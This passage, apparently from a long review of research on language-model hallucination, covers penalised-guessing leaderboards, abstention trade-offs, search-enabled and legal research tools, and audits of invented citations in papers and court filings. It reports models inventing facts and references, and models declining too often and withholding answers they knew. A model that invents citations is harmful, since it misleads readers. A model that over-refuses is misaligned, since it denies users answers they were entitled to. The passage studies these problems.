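If this is common, hallucinations may be most frequent for names that a model recognises but has learned little about, rather than for the rarest names, at least in models that decline readily. Such a model can decline a question about a complete stranger and give Einstein's birthday correctly, but it may recognise a minor public figure's name and invent the date. The results for larger models on invented names are compatible with this, since a larger model will recognise more parts of those names, but Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' features.

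Both studies examined models that are now old, and Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The studies show that familiarity can stop a model from declining to answer, but they do not establish what share of ordinary hallucinations arises this way.

### A ranking that penalises wrong answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, built *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test that penalises wrong guesses. A language model wrote the original version's 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer scores 0.

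In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By 5 September 2026, the best score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* ranking was 44, for GPT-6 Astra. The company then removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, came out too late to be included.

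Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which unusually leaves right answers out of the denominator. It divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. By this measure, GPT-5-thinking-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 33% and o4-mini's 99%.

The table compares two of the November leaders. The starting figures are Carbon's net score and hallucination rate and Fable's net score and accuracy. The other figures are approximations calculated from these, counting partial answers as zero.

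| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly answered | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, as a share of all responses not right) | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |
| Score with a penalty of 9 | 18 | −130 |

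Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. The two are eight points apart in the published ranking, and the gap grows to more than 40 points with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because a program that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate in the ranking, 1%. A model of that size can hold few specialist facts, so it presumably declined nearly every question. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) wrongly calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the best net score, but Gemini 4 Argon had a lower hallucination rate, 4%.

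The hallucination rate of Google's models has fallen sharply in a year. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, an earlier leader, answered 54% of the original questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Carbon's accuracy seems to be only slightly higher, but its hallucination rate is 11%. The change of questions can hardly explain this drop, because removing easy questions mostly removes correct answers, which are not part of the hallucination rate. Carbon must be declining to answer far more often when it does not know.

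There is little sign that developers have trained their models on the questions that Artificial Analysis has published. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average, with a correlation of 0.991. However, the ranking does not sort questions by how rare the facts are, so it cannot show whether Carbon declines to answer the most obscure questions when it does not know.

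### The cost of declining

Under the threshold rule, declining carries no penalty, but a user who gets no answer is worse off if the model knew it. If a refusal loses *c* points, the threshold falls to (*L* − *c*)/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer and half a point for a refusal, the model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 62.5%, instead of 75%.

Some models avoid errors partly by declining too much. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate (7.3%) of the six models on Jung and Gonen's full set, but it also declined comparatively often to answer questions about common things that do exist.

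Yona and colleagues argued in May 2026 that this trade-off is hard to escape. To decide which questions to decline, a model needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated without it. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

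The usual measure of discrimination is the chance that a model is more confident in a randomly picked right answer than in a randomly picked wrong one. Confidence assigned at random would give 50%. In the studies that Yona and colleagues collected, the figure was mostly between 70% and 85%. GPT-4o-mini scored near the bottom of that range when writing biographies, a task that Yona and colleagues consider close to answering questions about obscure facts.

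In one simulation, a model with discrimination of 71% got a quarter of its answers wrong. To cut its errors from 25% to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If the 5% is a share of all questions, then out of every 100 the model would go from 75 right and 25 wrong to 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 declined. It would lose 39 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as a right one does good. Even with discrimination of 85%, the model would lose about 28% of its right answers.

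Yona and colleagues disagree with Kalai and colleagues about what is holding models back. If the main problem is that grading rewards guesses, developers who stop rewarding them should see far fewer hallucinations, with modest drawbacks. But if models cannot distinguish their wrong answers from their right ones, better grading will mostly make them decline more often, including on questions they would have answered correctly. Yona and colleagues think that most of the past improvement came from teaching models more facts, and they suspect that teaching models to recognize what they do not know may be inherently difficult.

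Later results from Gemini 4 Carbon count somewhat against that suspicion. If Carbon would have got about 68% right by answering every question, then by declining it gave up roughly one in seven of its right answers and avoided most of its errors. That would make it much better than the older models studied at telling which questions it could answer correctly. But the ranking does not show how Carbon would have answered the questions it declined. If it could have answered many more of them correctly, it gave up more right answers than this estimate suggests.

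Yona and colleagues propose that models express uncertainty instead of either answering flatly or refusing. The wording should match what they call intrinsic uncertainty, so a model should sound less confident when it is more likely to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is easier than determining whether the answer is true, because it requires only information about the model itself. They admit that current models do it poorly, and that hedging every answer would give the reader no information.

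Asked when Jacques Hanegraaf was born, a model that hedges might say 1960, probably late in the year, but that it is unsure of the day. GPT-4 gave a date that was four weeks off, so a hedged answer would have kept the part it had right. Hedging is much less useful when the model has no information about the date. If it is guessing at random, "perhaps 3 July" is no better than "I don't know", and it may be worse if the reader copies the date without the "perhaps".

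Hedging also does not help with errors that a model repeats with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. Tests that accept hedged answers still need to penalize wrong ones. If a test gave credit for correct hedged answers and ignored incorrect ones, a model would score highest by guessing every time and adding "I'm not sure".

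## Tests of models that can search for the answer

A model that can look up a page that states a fact does not need to have learned that fact in training. If assistants can find such a page for most obscure questions, gaps in what they learned matter much less to users.

Recent systems with web search score well on short questions with one answer. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites SimpleQA scores of 90% for GPT-4o Search Preview and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. About 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room left for improvement. From memory alone, GPT-5 answered only about half of SimpleQA Verified correctly. The question sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so large that search probably accounts for most of it. Many of the questions are as obscure as the one about Matija Radović's basketball games.

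SimpleQA suits search particularly well. Two people had to agree on each answer, so the answers are findable and the sources mostly agree. When a genealogist asks about a great-great-uncle, the answer may not be findable, and any sources may disagree.

### The same models with search on and off

HalluHard tests longer answers to specialist questions. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The instructions require the tested model to cite a source for every factual claim.

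An automatic judge looks up a sample of the claims and reads the full text of the cited sources where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source does not exist as described or does not fully support the claim. For programming, it instead checks whether each answer uses packages or functions that do not exist. The table gives the hallucination rate as a percentage of claims for the first three subjects and as a percentage of whole answers for programming.

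| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude and cut it by nearly a third for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

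These figures probably overstate how much search improves the factual accuracy of the answers. A true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination, and in the legal questions, so does one with the wrong page number. Citing exact sources from memory is very hard, so a model without search can fail this test while getting the substance right.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted bad references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. Search reduced the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One claim cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when OpenAI had required answers that do not change. Fan and colleagues suggest that the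 models did poorly with research papers partly because they could not open PDF files from the links they found.

The judge also makes mistakes. In a check of just over 120 claims, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Some of the remaining hallucinations may therefore be the judge's mistakes, and it may have missed others.

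Half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. The comparison of results with and without search combines the two halves, so it does not show whether search helped more with the obscure papers.

### Legal research products

Commercial legal research tools should have an easier task than a general assistant, because they search professionally maintained databases instead of the open web. LexisNexis advertised that its tool's linked citations were "100% hallucination-free". In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested this tool and two from Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, for their paper *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

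The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Some came from bar exams, some concerned conflicts between courts or recent changes in the law, some contained a false premise, and some asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers marked every response by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, and as incomplete if it declined to answer or gave no sources for its main claims.

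| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | about 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 18% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving law that did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving reasoning errors | 28% | 61% | 49% |

The last three rows can add up to more than 100% because a response can fail in several ways. Ask Practical Law AI's low hallucination rate is misleading because the tool gave incomplete responses to most questions. If incomplete responses are excluded for all three tools, nearly half of its responses were hallucinations, about the same share as for Westlaw and more than twice the share for Lexis+ AI.

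All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 did from memory. This supports the use of retrieval, though the products also differ from GPT-4 in other ways. Magesh and colleagues made the questions difficult on purpose and do not claim that the rates apply to lawyers' ordinary queries. They did not sort the questions by rarity, but the hallucinations were not confined to unusual points of law. General questions, such as those from bar exams, also produced many errors, and rates were only slightly higher for questions about particular jurisdictions or times.

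The vendors have since released new products, including Lexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel that August, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, found that evaluations appear slowly and each covers particular tools and tasks. The later tests most similar to the 2024 study do not repeat it exactly.

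*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer survey tools from both companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. The Lexis tool, part of Protégé, got 64% right, and the Westlaw tool got 58%. The Lexis tool found only 29% of the provisions listed in the reference answers. The Westlaw tool found 91% but also reported hundreds that were not listed there. It accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers had to shorten the background to each question, which may have lowered its score. The researchers' own competing tool came first with 83%. One of them, Daniel Ho, also worked on the 2024 study.

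Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports more favourable results. On about 200 questions from law firms, three smaller legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT with web search scored 80%. When the score also included sources and presentation, all four scored higher than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the remaining products may be better than average. At least one of the participants is also a Vals AI customer.

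HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the 2024 study, so it is a partial retest with newer general-purpose models. About a third of the models' legal claims failed the check even with search, which suggests that these questions remain difficult. This figure is not comparable with Westlaw's 33%, which is a share of whole responses under different marking rules.

### Where a search can go wrong

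Suppose someone asks in which city John XIX, pope from 1024 to 1032, was born. The answer is Rome, but an assistant with search can still get this wrong at several points.

A model that can search may still answer from memory because it is already confident of the answer. Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs to recognise its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. The studies of search agents they cite found that the agents searched too much, so those studies do not show how often models skip a search they need.

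In a separate set of short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and papers and about invented ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented and tended to guess when it was real. This fits the earlier finding that a vaguely familiar name can keep a model from declining. The same familiarity might also stop a model from searching, but this evidence is indirect because Fan and colleagues measured refusals, not decisions to search.

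Even if the assistant searches, there may be no page to find. John XIX has an encyclopaedia article, but most of the people who worked for him do not. A search system may then return whatever looks most similar. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. A different judge had written the opinion, and the search system had probably matched the plaintiff's surname to the invented judge's first name. In the Vals test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular ruling or law and then answered from memory. This warns the user, but the answer is no more reliable than one given without searching.

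A search may return a page about the wrong person even when the right page exists. In *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the retriever Contriever returned a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch born in Latakia, Syria, for the question about John XIX. Contriever is a dense retriever, which turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It had seen few examples of such rare names in training, so it mostly matched the word "John".

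Zhang and colleagues measured how often the answer appeared in the first ten passages retrieved for questions from PopQA, the set based on Wikidata. NV-Embed is a newer and larger dense retriever, and BM25 is an older method that matches words. RPDR is Contriever with extra training on rare subjects.

| Retriever | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% |
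| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 81.3% |

Dense retrievers therefore have trouble finding information about rare subjects, just as models have trouble remembering it. This problem can be reduced, since extra training removed most of the gap. The figures are approximate, because a passage can contain the word "Rome" without being about the right person. They can also be too low. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 of RPDR's failures and attributed 28% to ambiguous questions or to correct answers worded differently. The comparison did not include commercial search engines, which may do better.

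Even the most relevant source can be wrong or out of date. In the unemployment insurance study, the reference answers came from an annual compilation by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. It listed ten states that had, or legally allowed, programmes to help unemployed people start businesses. Afane and colleagues' tool found nine of these and five more that the lawyers had missed. An assistant that copied the compilation would have repeated its omissions. After the researchers corrected such omissions in the reference answers, their tool's accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not rescore the commercial tools, whose accuracy might also have changed.

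HalluHard would not count a false claim as an error if the cited source made the same claim, because its judge checks claims against their cited sources. None of these tests varied the quality of pages about obscure people, so they don't measure how often assistants make errors because a page is sparse or wrong.

Finally, the assistant may misread a good page or add to it. Westlaw's tool wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Mistakes like this are hard to notice because the link leads to a real and relevant case.

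Long answers give a model more chances to make such mistakes. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on European data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. On data protection, GPT-5 with the BM25 retriever made about 18 claims per answer. Only 1.5% of its claims lacked support or contradicted the evidence, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one such claim. With a dense retriever instead, GPT-5 gave shorter answers, but 36.2% of them contained such a claim. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true.

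### Does the gap between common and rare facts close?

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, answer questions about rare and frequent subjects, first from memory and then with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly on PopQA and a similar test, EntityQuestions.

| | PopQA, rare | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, rare | EntityQuestions, frequent |
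|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 22.7% | 50.3% | 20.6% | 36.8% |
| Contriever | 29.7% | 52.7% | 32.5% | 38.4% |
| BM25 | 30.5% | 42.6% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| RPDR | 41.4% | 52.1% | 36.4% | 38.7% |

All three retrievers narrowed the gap on both tests, much as Kandpal's and Mallen's groups had found in 2023. With RPDR, the gap fell from 27.6 to 10.7 percentage points on PopQA and from 16.2 to 2.3 on EntityQuestions. BM25 narrowed the PopQA gap partly by lowering accuracy on frequent subjects, presumably because irrelevant passages misled the model. Accuracy remained low even with the best retriever, but GPT-3.5, which read the retrieved passages, was weak by current standards, and the marking rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference answers.

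HalluHard tested newer models on programming questions in Python and in Elixir, R and Scala, which are much less common in training text. With search, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's answers that used something nonexistent fell from 30.0% to 11.3% for Python and from an average of 32.8% to 17.3% for the other three. Claude Opus 4.5's share rose from 20.0% to 22.0% for Python and from 27.5% to 31.3% for the others. The gap between Python and the other languages did not close for either model. Each language had only 150 answers, three from each conversation, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

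In tests, models with search do best when the answer is a single fact on a page that is easy to identify. A current assistant with search can probably answer most such questions, no matter how rarely the fact appeared in its training text. Search is much less reliable when the answer must combine several sources or when the subject has a better-known namesake.

Search therefore narrows the gap, and much of what remains depends on the sources. To answer a question about an obscure fact, a model with search needs a correct page that it can find more than it needs many mentions in its training text. The two often go together because training text comes largely from the web, but a single good page may be enough for search even if the model could not learn the fact from that page in training. If the only record of the great-great-uncle is in a parish register that nobody has put online, search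 cannot find his birthday, and the assistant still has to recognise that it does not know.

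## Audits of invented references and court cases

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the questions. Audits instead search published work and court filings for falsehoods that a model probably produced. Most audits check references to papers and court rulings, because models often invent them and anyone can look up whether they exist.

References give authors, year, title, journal and page numbers in a regular form, and models have seen millions of them, so they can easily write a false one that looks real. The details are largely arbitrary, since a title hints at a paper's subject but not at who wrote it. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) tested several models by having them write references from memory on 50 computer science topics, and every model got author names wrong more often than any other detail. Legal citations are also easy to fake because they always follow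 the same format, according to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who collects court cases involving hallucinated material, in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) audits citations rather than technical statements because judging a technical statement often requires an expert, while checking whether a paper exists takes no knowledge of its subject.

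A model can also cite a real paper with the wrong details, which *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats as a separate kind of failure. An early study summarised in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number, in 24% of GPT-4's references to real works. Russinovich and his co-authors count a real work as hallucinated if its author list is substantially wrong. The two largest audits of 2026 look only for works that do not exist.

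### Two audits with very different totals

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for each reference's title in two large databases, allowing for small differences in spelling. Among the references that did not match, GPT-4o-mini removed those to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources, and corrected titles that software had extracted badly. The researchers then searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar. They left out references without a title, about 18% of the total, according to *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*.

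Some real references fail a search like this, for instance because the journal is obscure. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate just before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a baseline and counted only the excess as hallucinated. If 0.3% of references failed to match before ChatGPT and 0.7% fail now, the estimated hallucination rate is 0.4%. The method does not identify which unmatched references are invented.

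By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references in bioRxiv were invented, along with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences and law. The paper's best-known figure, 146,932 invented references in 2025, is partly a projection, because the data ended in August and the researchers extended the trend to December with an exponential curve. They also seem to have scaled up the PubMed Central sample to represent the whole archive, since their estimate of 8,140 invented references there in August is about ten times what the sample could contain at a rate of 0.27%.

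Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four databases, including Google Scholar, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that they used AI to exclude formatting differences, such as shortened titles.

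| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million, from three preprint archives and a sample of PubMed Central | 2.5 million, from PubMed Central's open-access collection |
| References | 111 million examined | 97.1 million checked |
| What counts as invented | The excess of unmatched titles over the rate before ChatGPT | Each reference whose title is in none of four databases |
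| Result | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 found in just over three years, in 2,810 papers |

Zhao's audit covers more archives, but this explains little of the difference. Its estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is twice the number that Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so their figure for late 2025 works out at roughly one invented reference in 7,700. Zhao's rate for PubMed Central is about 20 times as high, at one in 370.

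Much of this gap may come from a restriction in the *Lancet* audit. Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each paper it lists, and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could count it only if the reference carried a made-up number or one that belongs to another paper. In one of the first reports of the problem, ChatGPT gave real but unrelated PubMed identifiers to five invented papers, but many invented references probably have no identifier. If Zhao's 0.27% is right and nearly all the invented references lacked an identifier, they would make up about 1.2% of those that Topaz's team excluded, which is plausible.

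The *Lancet* audit may also have missed some invented references among those it checked. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the researchers estimated how many of the references they flagged were really fabricated, but not how many fabricated ones they missed. Their count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum.

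Zhao's estimate could be too low or too high. It misses invented references without titles, and it accepts any title that at least three other papers have cited, even if the work does not exist. But the excess could also include real works that have become harder to match. For example, a database may lack papers from its last few months, which only the newest papers would cite, although the Google Scholar search should find most of these. To check the method, eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each archive, and the share they judged to be invented broadly matched the estimates. Zhao's figure is therefore the better guide to the total, while Topaz's is better evidence about particular papers.

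Both audits found that the sharpest increase began in mid-2024. A smaller audit, *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), found a similar trend. It examined every paper from three major language processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one invented reference, and half of those came from the most recent conference.

### Invented references and affected papers

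The *Lancet* audit reports both the share of papers with at least one invented reference and the number of invented references per 10,000 papers. These figures are easy to confuse, but the second is higher because some papers contain several invented references.

| | 2023 | 2025 | First seven weeks of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers affected | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 277 |
| Papers affected, per 10,000 papers | 3.5 | 21.8 | 36.1 |
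| Invented references, per 10,000 papers | about 4 | 51.3 (last quarter only) | 56.9 |

HealthDay and Practical Neurology both give a "fabrication rate" of 56.9 per 10,000 papers without explaining that it counts fabricated references. A reader could easily conclude that 1 in 176 papers is affected, when the true figure is 1 in 277. The much-quoted twelvefold increase since 2023 is also for references. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

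Neither figure is the chance that a given reference is false. Even in early 2026, when 1 in 277 papers was affected, only about 1 in 7,000 checked references was invented.

The choice of unit may also explain why review articles had a 57% higher fabrication rate than other papers. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, so if this rate is also per paper, it would be higher for reviews even when each reference is equally likely to be invented. Readers are still more likely to find an invented reference in a review than in another paper.

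Most affected papers contain few invented references. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had one or two, though in one urology paper 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers in which at most a tenth of the references were unmatched. Rejecting the few papers that are full of invented references would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

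### Familiar names in invented references

Zhao and colleagues also checked the author names in invented references in arXiv papers. These names were 22.2% less likely than those in real references to match any known researcher, so models often invent names as well as titles. The researchers whose names did match had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in comparable real references.

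This suggests that a model fills a gap with a name that often appears alongside the subject in its training data. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. A prominent name also makes the reference more convincing, since a reader would expect that person to have written on the subject.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the way the researchers identified authors may make those named in invented references look more prominent than they are. They looked for someone with the same full name and at least one paper on a similar subject. An author named in a real reference will usually pass this test, even with only one publication, because the database contains that publication. A name in an invented reference passes only if someone with that name happens to have written about something similar, which is more likely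 for a prolific researcher or a name that several people share.

Another of their comparisons avoids this problem by using only real references. In papers that also contained unmatched references, the real ones were more often to work by productive and highly cited authors than the references in similar papers were. A model may have suggested many of these too. But the papers with unmatched references also tended to have less experienced authors, who may be more inclined to cite famous people.

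### Citation counts and correct references

If models invent references because the real ones rarely appear in their training data, they should reproduce references to highly cited papers more accurately. Niimi (2025) tested this in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, using a paper's citation count as a proxy for its popularity. Citation count correlated strongly with accuracy, and the model reproduced the details of papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations almost word for word.

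Kalai and his co-authors doubted that rarity could explain invented references, because few references appear only once in training data. But Niimi's result suggests that a paper may need far more than a handful of mentions before a model reliably reproduces its details, and most papers never come near 1,000 citations. Rarity could therefore matter a great deal even if few references appear only once.

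When a model chooses its own references, some of the papers may be wholly invented and so have no citations. A researcher must either exclude these papers or count them as having zero citations, and counting them as zero guarantees part of the correlation between citation count and accuracy. A cleaner test would start with real papers that have a range of citation counts and ask the model for the missing details of each.

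Other studies show which real papers models suggest. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarises one in which researchers removed the references from passages in 166 machine learning papers and asked three models to supply them. Only 64–68% of the suggested papers existed, and those that did had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. In a larger study with GPT-4o, about 90% of the existing papers it suggested were among the 10% most cited in their field. These results show that models tend to suggest famous papers, but not necessarily that they are unable to recall obscure ones, since a model asked for "a paper on image segmentation" can reasonably name the best-known one.

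*GhostCite* (2026) found that models tended to cite the same real papers when asked again, particularly famous ones such as the paper on U-Net, a widely used method for segmenting images. Invented references changed much more from one answer to the next. This supports the earlier suggestion that disagreement between repeated answers is a sign of guessing.

The share of references in *GhostCite* that were invented also rose with the stated year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. This may be because recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and some appeared after the models' training ended. However, the year in an invented reference is also invented, so the share would rise in the same way if models tend to put recent dates on references they make up.

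There is also fairly good evidence that familiarity with a subject affects how often a model invents references. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews about three mental disorders. It invented 4 of its 68 references (6%) on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which are less researched. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be likely by chance, and the type of answer was the same for all three disorders.

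Overall rates of invented references vary greatly between studies. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, collected six early studies in which ChatGPT had invented 51% of 732 references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten newer models identical prompts, and the share of references they invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

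### Court rulings before widespread search

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) is the main early study of legal hallucinations. It tested four models from 2023, without a legal database, on 5,000 rulings from each level of the American federal courts (the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals and the district courts). The models were asked simple questions about each ruling, such as who wrote it. The table shows the share of false answers from two of the models when the prompt included a few examples.

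| | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: which court decided the case | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| GPT-4: who wrote the opinion | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4: the citation | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5: which court decided the case | 0% | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5: who wrote the opinion | 83% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-3.5: the citation | 64% | 92% | 94% |

Across all models and all questions with a known answer, error rates were lowest for Supreme Court cases and highest for district court cases. Dahl and colleagues point out that the opposite pattern would serve most people who go to court better, since few cases reach the Supreme Court.

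However, court rank is an imperfect proxy for a case's popularity. The prompt for the first question gave each ruling's citation, which reveals the level of the court. There is one Supreme Court, but there are 13 federal courts of appeals and 94 district courts. A model that knew nothing about a case would still do worse at the lower levels, where it would have more courts to choose from. The rise from 0% to 83% therefore reflects both rarity and the number of plausible answers.

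GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern for citations, giving false ones for 69% of Supreme Court rulings and 27% of district court rulings. This may be because it declined to answer more often for district courts, since Dahl and colleagues didn't count refusals as errors. They write that refusals were generally rare, but this can't be true of every question. When asked for a quotation without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 made an error for 31% of Supreme Court rulings and 0.1% of district court rulings. It can hardly have memorized the district court rulings, so it must have declined nearly every time.

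Comparing rulings within the Supreme Court gives better evidence about rarity, because the court and the questions stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked the court's rulings by prominence, measured by how central each one is in the network of citations between cases. The models made fewer errors on more prominent rulings, and for three of the four models the error rate fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The models did best on rulings from the decades after the Second World War and worst on the oldest and newest ones.

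When the models got the author of a Supreme Court opinion wrong, they named some judges far too often. Some models tended to name the best-known judges, much as invented references tend to name prominent scholars. Llama 2 often named Joseph Story, an influential judge of the early 19th century. But PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean, who is better known for his dissents, so fame does not explain every error.

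These error rates come from older models. Current models know more, and many can search, but newer models with search still made many errors on HalluHard's legal questions.

### Charlotin's database of court decisions

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case against an airline, lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers $5,000.

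Many similar cases have followed, and Charlotin lists them in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. He includes a case if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. He generally leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
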